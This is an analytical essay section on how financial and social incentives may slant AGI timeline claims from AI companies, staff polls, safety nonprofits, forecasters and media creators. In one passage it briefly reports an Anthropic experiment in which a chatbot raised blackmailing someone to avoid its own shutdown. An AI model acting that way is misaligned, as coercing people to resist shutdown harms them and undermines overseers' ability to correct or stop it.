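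Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports two facts that bear on the charge. Anthropic had dropped its central safety pledge in February, which was never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. That makes its conditional offer to pause look like a weak commitment, since rivals were unlikely to meet the conditions. But Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion before the warning appeared, so the warning can't have caused it.

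### What the defenders reply

Many people have warned about AI when they had no chatbot to sell, some of them before any of these companies existed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

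This reply works better for claims about danger than for claims about dates. Turing didn't say that machines would take control soon. But in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He was wrong, even though he had no AI company and nothing obvious to gain.

People who leave AI companies make the same point more sharply. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of its IPO, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, who says that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Such a claim would be poor marketing for Anthropic.

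Warnings can also harm the company that gives them. Sacks's attack was one example, and by the time of Anthropic's IPO some of its old allies in the safety movement had come to regard the company as a threat. Warnings may also put customers off. Fortune (2026) points out that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminds people of crashes, and argues that Amodei is making the mistake they avoided. Amodei denies that warnings by AI executives caused the public's distrust, and blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. That view is convenient for someone who often gives warnings, but it may be correct.

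Neither reply proves that the companies are sincere. A warning could alienate the White House but still attract engineers and investors, and an executive might consider that worthwhile.

### Could anyone show the charge to be false?

In its loosest form, explaining companies' claims about AGI by their incentives can't help anyone tell an honest warning from a false one, because the explanation fits every possible statement and so gives each a likelihood ratio of 1. On this view, a company that says AGI is near and wonderful is courting investors, one that says it is near and deadly is boasting, one that says it is far away is lulling regulators, and one that says nothing is hiding something. *AGI Hype* partly admits this problem when it says that we can analyse the industry's incentives but can't present evidence of its intentions.

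The "can't" seems too strong, because court cases and leaks sometimes reveal what executives tell each other in private. If internal messages showed Anthropic's leaders laughing at the idea of recursive self-improvement while they published warnings about it, the charge would be close to proven. If the messages showed that the leaders were as worried in private as in public, that would be strong evidence against deliberate deception, though not against wishful thinking.

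Narrower versions of the charge can also be tested against public behaviour. If warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to give more of them when raising money and fewer once the warnings start to lose them customers. We would also expect companies to oppose any binding rule that follows from what they say. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts against the last prediction. The other major labs didn't support the law, so their record fits the charge better. Testing the fundraising prediction would require checking whether warnings and funding rounds cluster over several years, since two weeks in June aren't enough to show a pattern.

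Even if the charge were proven, we still wouldn't know when AGI will arrive, and *AGI Hype* takes no position on that. Its author asks only that policymakers review research from across the field before believing what Altman tells them, which would be sensible even if he were completely sincere.

### Why 91% of Anthropic's staff expect a Nobel-level discovery

Executives speak in public and have obvious reasons to choose their words. Their employees have less reason to perform when they answer an internal poll. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to the American public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. (This is a different milestone from AGI, since a system could make one great discovery and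 still be bad at ordinary office work.)

The two samples differ in ways that make the exact gap unreliable. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff, received 1,334 answers from all departments and didn't weight them. By November it had more than 5,000 employees, so those who answered were probably a minority and may have been the most enthusiastic. The public could choose "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's 39% had risen to 44%.

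None of this comes close to explaining a gap of about 50 points. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which no AI company ran, also found that experts and the public made very different predictions. The gap is probably real, and there are three obvious explanations for it.

One possible explanation for the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public is sorting. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and Anthropic may be more likely to hire them. Among the public, 39% said "yes", which is odds of about 0.64 to 1. Among the staff, 91% did, which is odds of about 10 to 1. Sorting alone could produce this difference if believers were about 16 times as likely as doubters to end up at Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't recruit from the public at random. If 70% of people with suitable skills already expected such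 a discovery, believers would only have to be about four times as likely as doubters to join.

Staff may also know something that the public doesn't. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. Some staff presumably also see models before release. A person who has watched several generations of a model improve has evidence about the trend that an occasional user lacks. However, staff and US adults largely agreed about what AI could already do, so any special knowledge staff have must be mainly about the speed of progress. Staff may instead be drawing bolder conclusions from the same facts.

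Self-interest may also have influenced the answers of Anthropic's staff. In August the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and employees with shares or options stood to become rich if investors believed in rapid progress. This could affect their answers without any lying, because people like to think that their work is historic and their shares are undervalued. More than half of the staff told Sacher and colleagues that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. In both groups, the people who expected AI to take over more of their work also expected higher unemployment. That is hard to explain as simple wishful thinking, although people who own shares in the company that makes the AI might still find the prospect comforting.

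The survey can't separate these explanations because all three apply to the same people. A typical employee chose to join Anthropic, works with its models every day and gains if it succeeds. The researchers asked everyone at one point in time, and the published comparison doesn't divide staff by what they believed when they joined, which models they could use or how much stock they held. According to Park, the researchers favour the explanation from experience. They may be right, but most of them work for Anthropic, and sorting or self-interest would have produced much the same numbers.

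Other comparisons could help show whether sorting, experience or self-interest explains the gap. If new employees already gave answers close to 91% on their first day, before they had used any internal model, sorting would explain most of it. If their answers started near 60% and rose over the following year, experience or self-interest would be the better explanation. Anthropic could then compare employees who have similar access to its models but very different amounts of stock. If outsiders who use AI agents all day and own no shares in an AI company also answered 90%, it would be hard to attribute the staff's optimism to money.

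## What researchers, nonprofits and forecasters gain

People who own no shares in an AI company still have interests that can affect what they say about AGI. Charities need donations, and professors need grants. Jessica Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, she argued that social and political pressures distort estimates of when AGI will arrive, mostly towards early dates, and that the public was "being duped into believing a lie".

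### Taylor's case

Taylor first argues that anyone who asks for a huge sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and that an AI project is worth more if success is near. Her example is the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain on computers. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, predicted a simulated human brain by 2019. The European Union then backed the project with €1.3 billion (Taylor's figure), but no simulated human brain appeared.

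Some of her details are inaccurate. She writes that people widely considered the project a failure by 2013, but it only began in October of that year, and hundreds of neuroscientists publicly protested against it in 2014. It ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. The bold date did come before the funding, as her argument requires, but to show that the date secured the funding, she would need to compare projects that promised quick results with projects that didn't.

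Fear of a rival can also bring in funding. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, which cost about $400 million and tried to create AI by running logical inference on many processors at once. American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the Defense Department began a large programme whose goals included tanks that could navigate by themselves. By the time the Fifth Generation project wound down in 1992, it had built prototypes with up to 1,000 processors that could do some reasoning, but nothing like a thinking machine. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start.

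The New York Times reported at the time that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get more money from Washington. This is Taylor's best historical evidence because it comes from people in the field, although they were anonymous and describing other people's motives. She heard something similar in conversations about AI risk, where people said that "we" must build AGI first because others would build it carelessly.

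She also complains about secrecy. An organisation she doesn't name said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but that it couldn't publish many of its reasons because they would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. An organisation with excellent secret evidence and one with none could make the same claim, so the mention of secret reasons should hardly change a listener's mind. Secrecy can still be justified, as it was for physicists who thought an atomic bomb might be possible. As a compromise, one commenter on the essay suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities and say how much of the forecast rests on reasons they won't share.

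Finally, Taylor argues that the field punishes its critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, a think tank, that the AI methods of the day had basic limits. He was right that those methods wouldn't be enough, but two leading AI researchers scorned the paper. Seymour Papert dismissed a third of it as "gossip", and Herbert Simon resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, remembered that colleagues who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public.

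Taylor's modern example is Gary Marcus. In 2018 Marcus pointed out that Yoshua Bengio now seemed to agree with a point Marcus had been making since 2012, that deep learning (the neural-network method behind today's AI) needed extending before it could reason. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, replied that Marcus was claiming credit for a familiar point and had no solution to offer. Yann LeCun said much the same. Taylor noticed that a rule against criticism without an alternative biases the debate. Critics who follow the rule have to propose another route to AGI, so the public hears only about ways AGI might come soon.

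That is a clever point, but the example doesn't fit it well. Lipton replied under the essay that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon, and LeCun was telling audiences that truly intelligent machines were very far off. They seem to have been quarrelling about credit. The ridicule has continued. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus names Altman, Brockman, Musk and LeCun among those responsible and says that their followers send him hate mail. But LeCun, like Marcus, doesn't believe that language models lead to AGI.

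Taylor claimed less than her title suggests. She attributed most of the distortion to motivated reasoning, in which people deceive themselves as well as others, and less of it to conscious lying. She wasn't certain that AGI would take longer than 20 years, and she allowed that some researchers might have private evidence. She was explaining why people held a belief she already thought was wrong, and she admitted that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found any merit in the technical arguments for near AGI.

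### Scott Alexander's replies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers among people who worry about AI, replied in the comments. He disliked the word "scam" because it suggests fraud, and he thought the essay switched between accusing people of fraud and accusing them of bias, which everybody has. He developed the point in a separate essay, *Against Lie Inflation*. One critic of that essay answered that unconscious bias also responds to incentives, so it shouldn't escape blame. This dispute matters less than the others to someone who only wants to know the date, because a forecast that is ten years too early is equally wrong whether or not the forecaster lied.

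Alexander also thought that Taylor had picked the wrong targets. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of those she criticised were professors. Another commenter doubted that this made much difference, because think tanks and universities sell expertise, and a new technology with great opportunities and great risks gives people a strong reason to buy it.

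Alexander added that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". He said he could find religious people biased towards thinking that AI would never happen, but their mistake wouldn't show that it was coming soon.

Alexander's best objection was that the essay left out biases towards late dates. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign adverts bias people towards it, without mentioning that the same things bias people towards the Republicans. He thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about biases towards late dates. If so, the essay she did write shouldn't change anyone's mind. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written the other essay without lying, and that a judge doesn't refuse to hear one side merely because people can argue for anything. But a judge hears both sides before deciding, which is what Alexander was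 asking for.

### How her scepticism looks now

Twenty years from Taylor's essay is 2039, so she could still be right. Her doubts look sensible given that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by then, though the panel used a demanding definition and answered before Astra. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Alexander's blog, puts the current range of discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with only people who expect today's methods to fail giving later dates. Alexander also has a stake in this, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*.

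Her reasons have held up less well than her deadline. On the technical question she largely deferred to Marcus, who had written in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. Models built on deep learning now do advanced mathematics. She was also alarmed by a figure that 73% of tech executives expected AGI within ten years, which would be 2029. That may still prove too early, but in late 2026 it no longer looks like a delusion. One commenter returned to the discussion after six years and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that, "whatever their incentives", AI's boosters had been right that people underrated it.

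### What academics gain by sounding sober

Taylor's essay lacked an account of the pressures towards late dates, but her commenters described some of them. AI has been through two "winters", in the 1970s and the late 1980s, when disappointed funders cut their support. According to one commenter, many researchers in 2019 feared another and regarded long timelines as the scientifically respectable view. In December 2018 the technology site VentureBeat reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis had both said AGI was nowhere close. Hassabis was then running a laboratory that depended on Google's money, so on Taylor's theory he should have been saying that AGI was near.

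A professor can win a grant without claiming that AGI is near. One commenter pointed out that saying "AGI is a long way off, but narrow AI will change everything" makes the field sound just as important and avoids awkward questions about machines taking over.

Academics may also want to protect a research programme. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a sceptic's warning to the effective altruism (EA) movement, cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling would lead to AGI. Scaling means training bigger models with more data and computing power, which few universities can afford. If scaling were enough, university laboratories would have much less left to discover, so academics have a reason to hope that it isn't.

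Researchers who doubted scaling may still be right. The question was also about scaling as a method, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI in 2032 by another route. But these doubters belonged to a large majority in 2025, so their view didn't risk isolating them from their colleagues.

### Why a forecaster might prefer to be late

On short-term questions, scoring gives professional forecasters a reason to be honest. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 10% to look sensible would raise the expected score to 0.25.

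Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for AGI in 2050, because nobody can calculate the score until 2050. Until then, a forecaster's reputation depends on what colleagues and clients find reasonable today. A forecaster who wrongly predicts 2028 will look foolish in 2029 because few others made the same mistake, whereas many will have shared a wrong forecast of 2055. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that investors, too, do better for their reputations by failing conventionally than by succeeding unconventionally.

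Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 may be an example. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current AI boom but says that this date "no longer seems plausible". Much of the error came from her estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which was far too low.

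A commenter on Alexander's blog suspected that social pressure had largely fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had got the input for algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted another until she reached a respectable date. Cotra later moved her dates earlier, in the same direction as opinion around her, and wrote that the change came mostly from thinking and talking to people, and less from events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose the input because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote the report. The commenter countered that her update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of which simply raised that input. This shows that a reasonable person in 2020 could have forecast an earlier date, but not that fear of ridicule stopped Cotra from doing so. The commenter conceded that the theory is worryingly hard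 to disprove.

Experts' AGI forecasts sometimes move together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, gave way to scepticism later in 2025, and came back suddenly in early 2026. Throughout this period, it says, AI just got a bit more useful every month. Experts copying one another would produce swings like these, but so would honest reactions to the same new models. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, so it has a reason to treat the sceptical period as a passing mood.

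### What safety groups need from a date

A near date helps a safety charity raise money, since donors may feel they can put off giving if they expect disaster only in 2070. But the largest donors don't necessarily favor near dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has made almost the reverse of Taylor's accusation. He believes that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had badly mistaken timelines, and that these timelines controlled funding and crowded out saner views. He isn't neutral either, because MIRI once received grants from Open Philanthropy and competes for the same money. But Open Philanthropy did publish Cotra's report, so an applicant who wanted to please it in 2020 had some reason not to give too early a date.

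It has also funded two groups associated with late dates: Epoch AI, which Ege Erdil co-founded and left in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute. That doesn't show that its funding leads to later dates, since Cotra moved hers earlier while she worked for the funder. Still, many of the organisations that publish timelines have depended on this one funder, so they are less independent of each other than they appear.

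A date that wins attention can become an embarrassment when it passes, or even before. *AI 2027* reached a huge audience, apparently including Vice President JD Vance. The forecasters behind it had always allowed for later dates, but they put 2027 in the title. By the end of 2025, it was the first entry in Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, which changed the year in the title to 2028 and then 2030.

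Some campaigners avoid the problem by not giving a date. Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, tells activists to talk less about timelines and choose plans that work whenever AGI arrives. She thinks forecasts cause panic and invite quibbling. She also says the risk of catastrophe has been "too high and too close" for at least two years. That claim sounds as urgent as a date, but it sets no deadline that could pass.

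### People who say they held back

Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Import AI 405* (March 2025) that he wanted to be "more forthright" about his belief that powerful AI was coming soon, probably during the current presidential term. He had so far recommended only policies that would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2040, because he feared that if he dramatised a danger and it didn't appear, people might ignore the next warning. A safety charity faces the same choice between warning forcefully and protecting its credibility.

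Willison (2025) wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he took Clark more seriously because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people who work in AI policy to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often", which suggests that some of them don't. When the essay appeared on a discussion forum, a moderator there admitted to having sometimes been more cautious than they now wished. People disagree about how common this is. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has accused people around Open Philanthropy of playing down their fears to avoid looking alarmist. Someone who knows Open Philanthropy's AI staff well replied that they had never pressed him to do that, although he agreed that some effective altruists are shy about their beliefs.

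Sceptics can face pressure too. Taylor says a respected figure in AI safety discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, because people who thought them through might build AGI sooner.

Alexander suggested a better way to find out: ask AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale. For now the evidence comes from people who volunteered it, and most of them had been holding back an alarming view. Someone at a safety charity who privately expects AGI in 2070 has much less reason to come forward.

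## What commentators and creators gain, and what audiences pay for

Newsletter writers, podcasters and video makers with an audience can earn a living from AI without building it or winning a grant to study it. Readers pay for subscriptions, advertisers pay to appear next to the work, publishers pay for books, and conferences and companies pay for speeches and private advice. A sponsor can also pay a creator to make something that promotes it, which is called a brand deal. *Explaining brand deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as buying access to a relationship that the advertiser doesn't own. US spending on creators, across all subjects, comes to $43.9 billion in 2026.

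The mix of income matters because subscribers and sponsors want different things. The technology site 404 Media gets the "vast, vast majority" of its money from paying readers, and one winter it had no newsletter sponsor for January or February, so it can risk annoying companies but not its readers. A podcaster who lives on sponsorship can lose a few listeners without much harm, but needs a large audience and has to consider which companies might buy the next advert.

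### An illustration: what a change of mind costs

Suppose a newsletter has 100,000 readers, 3% of whom pay $70 a year. Ed Zitron, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, has charged that price for the premium version of his newsletter. The 3,000 paying subscribers bring in $210,000 a year. If the writer announces that she was wrong about AI and a fifth of them cancel, she loses $42,000 a year. To replace those 600 subscribers at the same 3% rate, she would need 20,000 new readers.

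The writer would face the same loss whichever way she changed her mind about AGI. A tenured professor who changed her mind would lose no salary. The "fifth" is an assumption, and a writer might lose far fewer readers if she changed her view gradually or had always warned them that she might. But she doesn't need this calculation to feel the pressure, because she can see the cancellations after each issue.

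### Why competition doesn't remove the slant

It might seem that a more accurate rival would take her readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, worked out when that would happen. In their model, a newspaper receives some data, *d*, and prints a report, *n*. The difference between the two is the slant, *s*. Readers already hold a belief, *b*. They dislike slant, because it takes effort to see through, and they also dislike reports that contradict *b*. A reader who pays the price *P* gets satisfaction of

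ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where ū is the basic value of reading the news, χ measures how much the reader minds slant, and φ measures how much the reader minds contradiction.

If φ is zero, newspapers print the data as they are. If φ is positive and all readers share the same belief, the most profitable report is a weighted average of the belief and the data:

n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ)

Suppose a newsletter's readers all think AGI is 30 years away and dislike slanted reporting as much as being contradicted. If new evidence points to 10 years, the newsletter will report 20. If a competitor starts up, it will also report 20, and competition will lower the price without changing the slant.

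When readers disagree, competition makes each outlet slant its reports more. Suppose readers' dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2035 to 2055, and the middle date, 2045, is right on average. A single outlet serving all of them would slant its reports towards 2045. Two competing outlets would slant theirs towards 2030 and 2060, dates more extreme than any reader believes, although each report would still fall between the outlet's target date and the data. The outlets move apart because similar outlets have to compete on price, and the more they differ, the fewer readers will switch to save a few dollars.

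The outlets in the model slant the news by leaving things out, without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%, which one paper could report under the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and another under "Turnaround in Sight", each quoting a respected economist who agrees. Newsletters could slant the results of Anthropic's test of research judgement in the same way. A bullish one could report only how often the best model corrected researchers' wrong turns, and a sceptical one only how rarely models improved on the researchers' good choices.

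What Mullainathan and Shleifer call the conscientious reader, who reads both outlets, can recover the whole story if the outlets slant in opposite directions, because each prints the facts that the other omits. If both slant the same way, this reader learns no more than the less slanted outlet reports. Someone who follows five bullish podcasts may learn little more than they would from the most careful one.

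The model fits AI commentary only loosely, because much of the commentary is free, which makes competition on price matter less, and commentators don't all see the same data. People may also choose news they agree with because they want accuracy but can't check it. Someone convinced that AI is a bubble, for example, will think a writer who keeps praising it is careless. The commentator's incentive is much the same whether readers want agreement or accuracy. The Economist's *A Biased Market* describes how Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested the idea on American newspapers and found that a paper's slant followed its readers' politics much more closely than its owner's.

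### Bad news and headlines

Audiences also seem to prefer bad news, whatever they believe. The best evidence comes from the website Upworthy, which tested several headlines for the same story by showing each one to a random group of visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained the records of 22,743 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. They removed those in which the headline didn't vary, which left 12,448 experiments with about 205 million views. They had published their predictions before seeing these data.

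Each extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the share of viewers who clicked by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Visitors saw randomly assigned headlines for the same story, so the wording very probably caused the difference. About 1.39% of viewers clicked on a typical headline, so one more negative word would raise that to 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views. A gain this small matters only to someone who publishes a lot to a large audience.

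In the experiment, sad words increased clicks, fear words slightly reduced them, and anger words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger words would attract clicks. They suggest that these emotions may matter more when people decide what to share, since sharing is public, unlike clicking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* at least supports the broader point that bad news spreads. The experiment also covered only one clickbait site, Upworthy, more than ten years ago, and its visitors weren't choosing between stories about AGI.

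If the result does carry over, it helps both sceptics and alarmists, because "The AI bubble will wreck your pension" and "AI could kill us all" are both bad news. It disadvantages commentators who think AGI is near and will go well.

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for more than 300,000 subscribers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent its own shutdown. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. YouTube might have started recommending it for some other reason, but a creator who has had that experience is unlikely to go back to the milder word.

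### Audience capture

Spartz knew what he was changing and why, but in audience capture a commentator drifts more slowly towards what a paying audience wants to hear. The blogger Gurwinder popularised the idea in a 2022 essay, and swissmiss' *Audience Capture* (2022) quotes him describing it as "the gradual and unwitting replacement of a person's identity" with one made for the audience. Michał Zalewski, a security researcher quoted by Luu in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes a feedback loop in which a provocative opinion gets attention, which encourages a stronger opinion, until the opinion becomes a personal brand that its owner can't change.

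Many people find it plausible that audiences influence what creators say, but the evidence is thin. Jurg, Tuters and colleagues, in *Audience Capture*, set out to study whether audiences shape YouTubers' politics, whereas most earlier work had asked how YouTubers shape their audiences. *Shifting Climates* (2023) examined people who made YouTube videos about climate change and then moved to TikTok. The less their TikTok videos resembled their YouTube ones, the more closely viewers' comments matched the content of the videos (the correlation between resemblance and match was −0.57). We would expect this if creators adapted to a new audience and the audience rewarded them. But the measure compares wording, so a creator who chose new topics and kept every opinion could score as having changed a lot.

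Even very successful creators can come to feel overly dependent on their audience, according to research summarised by NYU Stern. PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the psychological burden* describes some who resist the pressure by not reading comments for 24 hours after posting, or by asking a friend to filter them.

Sorting could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. If a thousand people start newsletters about AI, those whose sincere opinions suit a large paying audience will gain subscribers, and the rest will stay small or give up. To distinguish sorting from capture, someone would have to track commentators' opinions from before they had subscribers, and nobody seems to have done that for AI.

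### What each story offers its buyers

A sceptical story can be a relief. An illustrator who fears for her job will be glad to hear from someone well informed that AI is mostly hype. People who disliked the technology from the start can also feel vindicated. In a passage of WIRED's profile of Zitron that Longreads reprinted, Tommy Craggs writes that Zitron offers his audience the "seductive promise of some great comeuppance for the industry". Zitron replied "I feel it in my soul" when an interviewer asked how he could be sure that a collapse was coming.

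Luu thinks Zitron's numbers are part of his appeal too. Admirers can share his anger and also point out that he has done the calculations. This market rewards harshness. In September 2025 Willison quoted the technologist Anil Dash, who agreed with nearly every common criticism of AI but complained that critics had turned criticism into a competition to be the most scathing.

An alarming story can give its audience a sense of importance and urgency. A viewer who believes the next few years could decide humanity's future may feel they know something most people around them don't, and that they have a reason to act. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he strikes up conversations in bars and airports by saying "I think we might all die," and that people ask to hear more.

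Optimists can offer readers the hope of getting rich by buying the right shares before everyone else does, or of being saved by a cure that AI finds in time.

None of these is reliable. Scepticism can be frightening, because an AI bubble would probably burst. *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) discusses an investment boom that could crash the US stock market and start a recession. In June 2026 a Salon (2026) interviewer told another critic, who wanted the bubble popped as soon as possible, that this sounded like "out of the frying pan, into the fire".

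Warnings about AI don't always attract an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction lowest among its worries about AI, after job losses and damage to relationships. So we can't assume that alarmists are just giving people what they want, since some are promoting a message that few people asked for.

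### Ed Zitron and two bullish counterparts

Zitron earns money from criticising AI and from promoting it. He runs EZPR, a public relations firm, and *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron* (Craggs 2026, first published online in October 2025) reports that its clients include AI companies. His newsletter grew from 300 subscribers to more than 60,000, according to Kawasaki. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush 2025) put the figure at more than 80,000 by October 2025, and Zitron now gives it as 105,000 in *About Where's Your Ed At*. He doesn't say how many pay. He also hosts a popular podcast and has a book due in 2027.

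His two businesses give him opposite incentives. His readers pay for attacks on the AI industry, while his public relations firm, EZPR, does better if AI startups have money to spend on publicity, which they wouldn't have after a crash. The conflict is limited, because a small company with a useful AI product doesn't need AGI to be near or OpenAI to be a good business. But if the income from EZPR affects his writing at all, it should make him kinder to AI, so the suspicion that he exaggerates for money has to be based on his newsletter, podcast and book.

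Craggs asked whether the rants had lost him any public relations work. Zitron said no, though one client had thought him a little mean to Sam Altman. He told the client, "this isn't about you." In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron (2025) rejects the idea that he has "some hidden agenda or bias toward doom" and says he is alarmed by the financial waste and environmental damage he sees. He sells sponsorships in the newsletter but says he doesn't need them.

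Luu finds that Zitron's predictions have mostly failed, but notes that Zitron admitted in mid-2026 to limited improvement in AI. A writer completely captured by his audience might not have done that. Luu also discloses that he holds stakes in AI companies through index funds and a few early investments, and that he once failed an interview at an AI lab.

The nearest bullish equivalent with published figures is *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch, 2025) estimates that it took in about $500,000 over two years from sponsors and YouTube. The podcast's name presents AI as a revolution, and if progress stalled, listeners and sponsors would have less reason to stay. Labenz told Abramovitch that an estimate of $500,000 for production and his salary was approximately right, and he shared his YouTube data. He was unusually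 open about the money, but his answer doesn't address whether it affects his opinions.

Investors who write can have far more at stake. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. At a common fee of 2% a year, a fund of that size would collect $30 million annually, about 140 times the income of the invented newsletter. The essays helped make him known to the kind of people who invest in such funds. He mentioned the firm on the essays' website, so readers could allow for it. Unlike a newsletter writer, he also has clients who lose money if he is wrong.

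Much of what the public knows about Zitron's business comes from WIRED, which also has a stake in this market. CJR's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026) reports that the magazine gained more than 200,000 subscribers in a year while covering the technology industry critically.

### Creators paid to carry a message

When AI companies pay creators directly, they are mostly buying ordinary advertising. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, summarising a Business Insider report in October 2026, names Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies courting influencers, and puts some of the offers at five to seven figures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's campaign. A video about planning dinners with ChatGPT contains no forecast about AGI, but being paid to make it gives the creator a reason not to call the industry a scam.

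Creators can lose fans by taking AI companies' money. The Verge's *Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money* reports that fans turned against several well-known filmmakers after they posted videos showing off Higgsfield, an AI video platform. A creator whose audience hates AI can therefore face a backlash for saying anything good about it, paid or not.

Political campaigns buy opinions more directly. In October 2025, Axios's *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported the launch of Build American AI, which promotes federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund whose supporters include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In May 2026, WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* reported that a marketing agency working for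 Build American AI was offering creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI. WIRED learned of the offers because the agency had invited the article's author to take part.

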